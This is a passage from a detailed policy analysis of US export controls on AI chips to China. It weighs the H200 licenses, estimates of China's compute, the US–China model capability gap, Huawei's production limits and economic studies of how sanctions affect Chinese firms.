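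Washington may have asked for something in private. Trump allowed H200 sales to China after his October 2025 meeting with Xi, and the truce from that meeting was still holding, somewhat shakily, a year later. If keeping the truce was the unstated condition for the chips, Beijing met it. But China kept the truce while turning down most of the chips, which suggests that it valued other parts of the deal more, such as lower tariffs.

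Washington also appears to have made concessions to Beijing. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off on restricting DeepSeek, the memory chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Trump suggested in November that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments responded that Commerce had opened an investigation of the company in 2024. Nobody has shown that the H200 licenses were part of the same restraint, but if Washington holds back its own controls to protect a truce, it will have trouble persuading Beijing that it would revoke a license.

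### The case for the licenses and the case against

The Commerce Department defends the licenses mainly by pointing to how strict they are. It told reporters that the January rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Before Congress, Kessler pointed to the small number of chips that had shipped, which he called "the bottom line" for the American people.

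That answer works only for someone who wants to keep chips from China. Kessler had said in January that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and by that standard trivial shipments are a failure. Beijing also did more than the license terms to keep sales low, since BIS had approved ten times as many chips as Nvidia seems to have sold.

Huang made the commercial argument more directly in April, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Beijing's conduct weakens this argument, because Washington could not keep open a market that Beijing was closing. But the huge orders for the RTX Pro 5500 support it, because they show that Chinese companies still want to build on Nvidia's hardware when both governments let them.

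At the July hearing, according to AsiaOne, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of using export controls to bargain with Beijing and of loosening existing protections. He noted that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its list of restricted firms since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, was more concerned with loopholes. He argued for a law on remote access because controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", and the House passed his bill before BIS acted. The November rule addresses much of Lawler's complaint but none of Meeks's.

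Meeks's complaint is harder to dismiss because the bargaining obtained nothing that lasted. The committee's Republicans also worried about chips that Chinese companies already had. In July Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why BIS's May guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a license should report themselves.

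The reported stock in Hong Kong raises the same problem on a larger scale. Those chips have already left the United States, and Hong Kong's government does not enforce unilateral American sanctions. BIS could still forbid the buyers to move the chips and punish any buyer that did. But if the figure of 600,000 is anywhere near right, Beijing could approve the imports it has so far refused and add several times as many H200s to the mainland's stock as Nvidia sold in the quarter to October.

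## Measuring the effect on Chinese AI laboratories

Nvidia sold between 36,000 and 80,000 H200s to China under license in the quarter to October 2026. To tell whether these chips changed what Chinese laboratories built, we need to know how much compute the laboratories already had, whether the new chips added to it or replaced chips they would have rented or smuggled, and whether any extra compute led to a different model. Analysts have reasonable counts of chips, but only patchy disclosures about training and almost no evidence that isolates the effect of a license on a model.

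### Counting China's compute

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one because its arithmetic speed is the same as the H100's, although its memory is better. An H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Their share had been falling, and Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later estimated from customs records that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents,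 or 14% of the roughly 20 million worldwide.

The three estimates conflict less than they seem to because they count different things. The table adds ChinaTalk's figures one channel at a time and divides each running total by 20 million.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Running share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2% |
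| Huawei | 700,000 | 560,000–1.1 million for all Chinese makers | 6% |
| Other Chinese makers | 200,000 | (included above) | 7% |
| Smuggled | 450,000 | 190,000–1.3 million | 9% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 14% |

Epoch's 5% covers only the first two rows, which come to 6% here. Everything physically in China comes to 9%, close to the 10% from customs records, and rented chips make up the rest of the total. These estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk took its counts of Nvidia and Huawei chips from Epoch. A companion article estimated the computing power Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. That is a better check, but ChinaTalk's 90% range still runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world total.

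Measuring chips in H100-equivalents can mislead. ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, a conversion rate of about 0.15. But the H20's fast memory makes it roughly equal to the H100 at running finished models, so blocking it in April 2025 deprived Chinese companies of far more capacity for serving users than that rate implies. The unit probably overstates the capacity of other chips, since Huawei's may not reach their rated speed and Nvidia won't repair a cluster of smuggled ones.

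### Which chips a license decision affects

ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of China's compute was in other countries. The biggest unknown is a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, with the American company Oracle. Alibaba and Tencent have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The top figure seems to be the most that cloud companies could have had left to rent out, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese companies did rent.

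Chinese laboratories appear able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data between countries. During training, the chips exchange data inside the data center, and the engineers in Beijing mostly send instructions. Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, has since trained its largest model with a great deal of rented compute.

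Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is somewhat above ChinaTalk's figure and would be about a third of the compute in China. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, or about 10% of China's training capacity, though the true share could have been from 1% to 40%.

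Epoch's figures for smuggled computing power roughly triple from 2024 to 2025, the year Washington blocked the H20. Epoch attributes part of the rise to changes in the controls. But the number of smuggled chips grew by only about two-thirds. The rest of the increase came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. They would have wanted those chips even if Washington had not blocked the H20.

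Chinese companies also changed how they got chips. Renting became the more popular route after Washington cracked down on smuggling in late 2025, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that summarizes reporting by The Information. So the effect of a license is the number of chips delivered minus the number the buyer would have obtained another way. If a company that received 10,000 H200s canceled a plan to rent 6,000 similar chips in Malaysia, the license added 4,000.

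Even if every licensed H200 were a net addition, 80,000 of them would add less than 3% to ChinaTalk's total. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers a channel more than twelve times as large. If controls changed what Chinese laboratories built in 2026, the change more likely came through rented chips than through H200 licenses.

### What laboratories disclose about training

The best-documented case is DeepSeek. It released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, a month later. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) say in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the models relied on H800s, the chip Nvidia made to satisfy the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek says the same.

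In its technical report, DeepSeek says the final V3 training run took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $5.6 million. This figure excludes earlier research, failed experiments, staff and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, using 512 H800s.

Washington stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023, 14 months before V3 appeared. By then, according to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers had bought about 116,000 of them, so the 2,048 used in the V3 run were less than 2% of the H800s in the country. No plausible license decision would have made that many chips unobtainable. But a shortage can limit how many experiments a laboratory runs before the final training run, and the $5.6 million figure doesn't include those experiments.

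Answering questions on Reddit in November 2025, Moonshot's staff said they trained on H800s and had fewer chips than their American rivals. They also declined to endorse a widely reported training cost of $4.6 million, because most of the spending goes on research and experiments.

The 2026 disclosures are more useful on where laboratories get their chips than on cost. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Parekh reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and that this access was vital to training K3. After the November rule, Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia. This is the clearest case so far of an American control changing a Chinese laboratory's plans, though nobody yet knows how it will affect the next Kimi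 model.

DeepSeek's V4, released in spring 2026, runs on a Huawei chip, the Ascend 950PR, according to the newsletter AI Central. This doesn't show that DeepSeek has stopped needing Nvidia for training, because a model can train on one company's chips and run on another's. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counted only two Chinese models that had been trained on Chinese chips. Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, provided a small example of such training in January 2026, when it said it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware. Alibaba has combined projects in Southeast Asia, chips of its own design and a license for 75,000 H200s.

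### What their leaders say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. He said Alibaba used most of its computing power to meet customers' demand, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Tencent spent less on equipment in 2025 than it had planned and blamed the supply of chips.

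David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cited such statements from Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek in testimony to Congress in June 2026 as evidence that compute is China's main constraint. People who favor tight controls have reason to quote these statements, but the executives also have motives for making them, since a shortage gives them an excuse for falling behind and an argument for easing the controls. They have also said the opposite when it suited them. In May 2025, a month after Washington blocked the H20, Tencent's president told investors that the company had enough good chips to train several more generations of models.

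Technical documents and product changes are harder to dismiss. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that DeepSeek planned to use more. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that in November 2026 DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for non-paying users to save scarce computing power.

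Chinese laboratories are short of compute partly because they have less money. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the start-ups' lack of compute to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Even without export controls, Chinese laboratories would probably have had much less compute than American ones.

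However, the controls can also affect budgets. Tencent's shortfall shows that a company may spend less because it can't buy what it wants, and investors may give less to a start-up that can't get chips. An estimate of the controls' effect on compute should therefore subtract only part of the gap that budgets could explain.

### The capability gap and the dates of license changes

The most common measure of the gap is how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

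Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 vary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed at the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and that the gap was widening. The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

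*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 then came closer, ranking third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. On 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat OpenAI's model on 19 and Anthropic's on 12. Parekh reports that in October DeepSeek researchers put the gap at three to six months. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, which is consistent with the DeepSeek estimate, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

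The gap looks smaller when measured in percentages. The American lead had shrunk to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The earlier figure is a range and the later one is a single number, so they may not come from the same test. A gap of a few percent can also represent many months of work when both models score near the top of a scale.

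The table sets these measurements beside the main changes in access.

| Change in access | Gap measured around then |
|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023: the best chips, then the A800 and H800, need licenses | 17.5 to 31.6 points in May 2023 |
| April 2025: the H20 needs a license | About 2% in early 2025 |
| January 2026: H200 licenses become possible | 2.7%; about eight months for V4 Pro (CAISI) |
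| August 2026: first Chinese import permits for the H200 | Three to six months in October (DeepSeek researchers) |
| November 2026: licenses for data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies | Too early to measure |

The gap closed fastest between 2023 and early 2025, just after Washington tightened the controls, but the timing alone is not good evidence that the controls helped China.

### Why the dates can't settle the cause

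A model released today reflects chips bought a year or more ago. DeepSeek's H800s, if it bought them legally, arrived by October 2023, and V3 came out at the end of 2024. If a laboratory needs three months to install new chips, six for experiments, two for the final run and two for refining and testing, a change in supply would first affect a model released 13 months later. On that hypothetical schedule, the H20 block of April 2025 would affect models from May 2026, and the H200s that arrived in autumn 2026 would affect models released in late 2027. Kimi K3 came out before Beijing had issued its first import permits, so it can't be used to measure the effect of licensed H200s.

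Distillation also narrows the gap, without any transfer of chips. A laboratory trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing this far more aggressively in September 2026, according to Parekh. The DeepSeek researchers who put the gap at three to six months thought it could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. If they are right, a good part of China's closeness to the frontier has depended on access to American models. Anthropic argues that Washington should tighten compute controls and disrupt distillation. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would gain from both measures, but the DeepSeek researchers had no such reason to exaggerate how much distillation helps them.

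The crackdown on copying and the rule on rented chips came within three months of each other. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats them as a single constraint, and laboratories experience them together. If the gap widens in 2027, comparing dates won't show how much each measure contributed.

A better test would compare laboratories that lost different amounts of access at the same time. ByteDance had a large cluster in Malaysia, while some rivals depended more on chips in China. If the laboratories that relied most on rented chips fall further behind the others after the rule takes full effect, compute is the likelier cause, because American companies are policing copying by all of them. The test would require laboratories to reveal where they train and would have to account for differences in money and talent.

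### Did scarcity make the laboratories efficient?

The controls led DeepSeek's engineers to work around slower hardware, but the workaround gave them no advantage over a laboratory with faster links. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800s to satisfy the 2022 rule, so DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. This recovered performance that the H800 had lost, and engineers with H100s would have had much less reason to do it. DeepSeek's low training cost is still the usual evidence that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less.

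V3's other savings would have helped on any chip. The model uses only a small part of its weights for each word, and it does much of its training arithmetic in 8 bits, which is faster than the usual 16. American laboratories, which had plenty of chips, were pursuing the same kinds of savings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was about what the existing trend of falling costs predicted. He supports export controls, but others had measured the trend he cites.

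In a broader study, Jin and colleagues found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to research elsewhere, toward saving computing power, for example by compressing models or running them with less of it. Developers in China also made more copies of open language-model projects to work on around major American policy events. The weekly increase was 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

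The study reports an association and doesn't claim to prove causation. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and Chinese companies rushed to respond to ChatGPT as well as to the rule. A company with little money would also have chosen cheap methods, whether or not it could import H100s.

Even if scarcity made the laboratories more efficient, they could still have been better off with more chips. Effective compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by how much useful training each one does. If the controls left a laboratory with a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have had, and scarcity made it twice as efficient, its effective compute would be 40% of what it would have been without controls. Scarcity would have to make it five times as efficient to make up for the missing chips. And because DeepSeek publishes its methods, American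 laboratories could apply them to many more chips.

DeepSeek and Moonshot still wanted more chips after they had become efficient. DeepSeek's V3.2 report presented more compute as the way to fix its model's gaps in knowledge. Moonshot, once it could rent Nvidia chips abroad, built the largest open-weight model anyone had released. These choices add to the evidence that more chips would have improved results anyway, which is stronger than the evidence that scarcity helped China, although nobody has estimated the size of either effect well.

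### What large H200 sales would have added

When Trump allowed H200 sales, analysts published scenarios that mostly assumed China would receive many of the chips. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. It estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7.

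In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated that the looser policy would shrink the gap between the best controlled chip and the best one China could buy from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. That 6.7-fold improvement equals the ratio between the H200 and the H20. The calculation compares individual chips and does not account for how many China buys.

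Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that export rules should protect America's lead in total compute instead of keeping China a chip generation behind. By that standard, the figure to track is the quantity of chips delivered.

The next table applies several quantities to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million and compares them with the world's total compute at the end of 2026. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the compute sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the world's total grows at the same rate, it will rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million at the end of 2026.

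| H200s reaching Chinese companies | Number | Addition to China's 2.8 million | Share of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that sellers applied to export | 3.44 million | 123% | 7% |
| All that BIS had approved by May 2026 | 880,000 | 31% | 1.8% |
| Stock reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 21% | 1.2% |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to October 2026 | 36,000–80,000 | 1–3% | Under 0.2% |

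The additions are somewhat too large because China's own total grew during 2026, and the first two rows count AMD's chips as H200s. The last column shows why a fixed number of licenses matters less each year. An approval for 880,000 chips would have equaled 4.4% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and less than half that share a year later.

IFP's scenario depended on Washington approving the chips, Nvidia making them and Beijing letting them in. Washington approved a quarter of what sellers asked for. According to IFP, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026 and then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing. The Commerce Secretary confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. The scenarios reasonably estimated how many chips the policy permitted but greatly overestimated how many would arrive. They also tended to count each licensed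 chip as additional, although some would have replaced rented or smuggled chips.

National percentages can understate how much a delivery matters to one laboratory. Several Chinese internet companies reportedly obtained about 10,000 H200s each, nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Beijing intended the chips it let in to be used for training. They could noticeably improve the next model of a company that had been short of chips for experiments. That model would probably appear in 2027, after the rule on rented chips and the crackdown on copying had also taken effect.

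## Measuring whether the controls sped up China's own chips

The effect of export controls on China's chip industry is the difference between what Chinese chipmakers have done and what they would have done without the controls. Critics say the controls backfired because Huawei will make far more AI computing power in 2026 than Nvidia has sold to China under license. But China was building a chip industry long before October 2022, so Huawei might have made some of those chips anyway. We also have to separate demand for Chinese chips from the capacity to make them, because a ban can lead a Chinese cloud company to order from Huawei the next day, but the factories that would fill the order take years to equip.

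### Chinese AI chips before October 2022

China's government created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and gave it about 139 billion yuan. A year later it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of the country's core components and materials by 2025. Cambricon, a Beijing company founded in 2016, designed the AI part of Huawei's 2017 phone processor. Huawei announced its own data center chip, the Ascend 910, in October 2018, seven months before BIS put the company on the Entity List.

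A 2026 article from the Asia Society argues from this history that the controls did not create Beijing's interest in self-sufficiency. It also argues that they forced Chinese companies onto inferior hardware at a critical time, as Washington intended. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes that the controls made the push for autonomy more unified and urgent. Both accounts can be right, because Beijing may have wanted Chinese chips since 2014 while Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's until Washington restricted sales.

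The chip fund gives a crude measure of how much more urgent the push became. If the third round had grown by the same percentage as the second did in 2019, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. The third round, in May 2024, was 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. That leaves about 44 billion yuan that could be attributed to the 2022 controls. This probably understates the effect of American pressure in general, because the second round came after Washington had cut off ZTE and restricted Huawei. The fund is also only one channel of state support.

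TSMC made Huawei's early Ascend chips in Taiwan until American rules stopped that supply in 2020. Without those rules, Huawei would probably have kept ordering from TSMC, on better processes and in larger numbers than any Chinese factory can manage. So the controls may well have reduced the number and quality of AI chips that Chinese companies design, while increasing the share made in China. It is much more plausible that the controls sped up China's chip factories than that they sped up the chips its companies design.

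### What followed each American decision

| American decision | What followed in China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023: limits on the best chips | Third round of the chip fund, May 2024 |
| April 2025: H20 blocked | Huawei plans to double output of its best chip in 2026 |
| July 2025: H20 reopened | Officials discourage H20 orders and bar foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers |
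| December 2025: H200 allowed | Beijing admits limited numbers, mainly for training |

Reuters reported the rule on state-funded data centers in November 2025. It applied even to data centers already under construction, and if one was less than 30% complete, its operator had to remove any foreign AI chips already installed.

Chinese chipmakers planned for much higher sales. Huawei intended to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News. Cambricon aimed for half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited by the technology site 3DTested. JP Morgan analysts were more cautious, estimating 300,000 to 350,000 large chips for Cambricon in 2026 and up to 480,000 in 2027, according to 3DTested.

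Some of the growth rates are high because they start from a small base. Biren, a smaller chipmaker, had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, nearly 2,000% more than a year earlier, according to *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026). That implies revenue of about $9 million in the first half of 2025. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in a single quarter were 13 times Biren's half-year total.

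Huawei probably now leads China's AI chip market. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's there, though the company conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Hart reports a projection that Huawei will hold about 60% of the market by the end of the year. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that Huawei and Cambricon would probably gain share in AI servers as Nvidia retreated.

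To see whether the controls sped up China's chipmaking, we have to count the chips it makes, not its market share, which rises whenever a competitor leaves. Suppose Chinese companies buy a million Nvidia chips and 500,000 domestic ones. If Nvidia's sales then fall to zero, the domestic share jumps from 33% to 100%, even if China makes no more chips than before.

### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute. Even at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

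The next table breaks down Epoch's estimate by the source of each chip's memory, which matters most. The last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100, roughly as Epoch does, and attributes the rest of the total to the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, low bandwidth | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 345,000 |
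| Ascend 950DT | Chinese, high bandwidth | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign, smuggled | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 44% of Huawei's compute for the year therefore depends on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's chips are a Chinese substitute for Nvidia's, but nearly half of this output would not exist if Huawei relied on Chinese factories alone.

The 950 is well behind Nvidia's best chips. It does about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300. It is about half as fast on 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap is smaller per dollar. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch assumes, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

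Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. He calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would produce about 4% of Nvidia's compute, falling to 2% in 2027. McGuire wants to keep the controls, but his figures rest largely on Huawei's own published plans.

Chinese output is too small to rival Nvidia's, but it is already large enough to weaken a threat to revoke H200 licenses, because a Chinese laboratory cares more about what it can buy than about Nvidia's worldwide output. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are about as many as all the H200s and MI325Xs that BIS had approved for China by May 2026, and at least 11 times what Nvidia sold under license in the quarter to October. They would add almost a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute at the end of 2025.

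Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in inference, the running of trained models. Tom's Hardware reports that real competition is emerging there, while Chinese chips still fall short for training. Beijing made the same distinction when it let in H200s for training and asked companies to run models on domestic chips.

### Where production gets stuck

A chip factory prints circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. The Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses older machines and prints a single layer in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. According to Epoch, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's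 next generation fits 224 million. Epoch expects that twofold gap to last until at least 2030, because China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before then.

The next limit is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the chip's area. Huawei's 910C contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 has two of about 400. With an invented rate of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones, so the same wafer would give about 70% more usable silicon. That is probably why Huawei shrank the dies, even though it made the new chip slower on paper than the old one. The Asia Society article puts SMIC's yield on its most advanced process at about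 a third of TSMC's, and its costs at 40% to 50% higher.

Huawei avoided this problem for a while by using TSMC's dies. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out within nine months, but forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by then to replace it.

Memory has since become the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. These chips read their data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024, and CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, was producing very little at the start of 2026. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay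 at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

Huawei responded by giving the 950PR cheaper, slower memory. At 1,600 GB a second, the 950PR can read through a 100 GB model 16 times a second, compared with 48 times for an H200. Huawei therefore sells the chip for processing users' prompts, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. Generating the answer depends more on memory speed, so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT.

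In packaging, the next step, a factory mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a densely wired base layer. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, although SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain, a factor of about 3.3, must come from larger dies or more dies per package. But one bad part can ruin the whole package. If each part had a 99% chance of being attached correctly, a six-part package would work 94% of the time and a 20-part package only 82%.

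Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. Epoch's totals imply about 80% on paper, so software and other practical problems seem to reduce the 910C's performance relative to the H100 by about a quarter. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

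Of these limits, only software improves quickly when Chinese companies must use Huawei's chips, because every new customer finds faults for Huawei to fix. Extra orders don't supply lithography machines or HBM. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply cannot keep up with demand. So keeping Nvidia out adds little to China's chip output in the short run. Over several years, a protected market could still help by giving Huawei and its suppliers the confidence and money to expand.

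The controls on chips and the controls on chipmaking therefore have opposite effects on China's chip development. Denying H200s increases China's demand for its own chips, while denying lithography machines and HBM makes it less able to build them. People who ask whether "the controls" sped up Chinese chips usually combine the two, but a revocable chip license affects only the controls on chips.

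### What studies of controlled companies found

Economists can estimate what would have happened without a control by comparing companies it affected with similar companies it missed. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted sales of certain dual-use goods to China. BIS had drafted a list covering 77 customs categories and then dropped 18. Liu and colleagues compared two groups of Chinese companies before and after 2007: those that had imported goods on the final list and those that had imported only goods from the dropped categories.

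Imports of the controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% overall, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed 361% more patents related to those goods.

This is the best evidence that controls stimulate innovation in the target country, but the 361% increase started from a low base. Patents per supplier rose by 0.07 a year, from about 0.02. Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, so they could have counted companies that entered the business because of the rule as existing suppliers. BIS also dropped goods partly because China could buy them elsewhere, which gave the comparison companies less reason to innovate. When Liu and colleagues matched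 the companies more closely, the result for research spending lost statistical significance, but the patent results held up. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the patents led to better products.

Studies of the Entity List disagree about its effect on Chinese firms' innovation. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, compared 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang) also found a short-term decline in innovation for 2010 to 2017, partly because the firms imported lower-quality products. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending between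 2015 and 2022. But *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that listing raised firms' research intensity by 16.58% in the following year, partly through government subsidies.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the studies measure. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise when revenue falls. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, without making firms much more likely to fail. If a firm with revenue of 100 spent 10 on research, and its revenue then fell to 42 while its intensity rose by 16.58%, it would spend about 4.9 on research, or half as much as before. The samples differ, so this doesn't show that the firms studied by Hu and colleagues cut their research,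 but a rise in intensity isn't enough to show that they did more.

The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in the fields that supply sanctioned technologies while falling in the fields that use them, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding. Applied to chips, this suggests that the controls hurt Huawei and helped the Chinese companies that sell it memory, materials and equipment.

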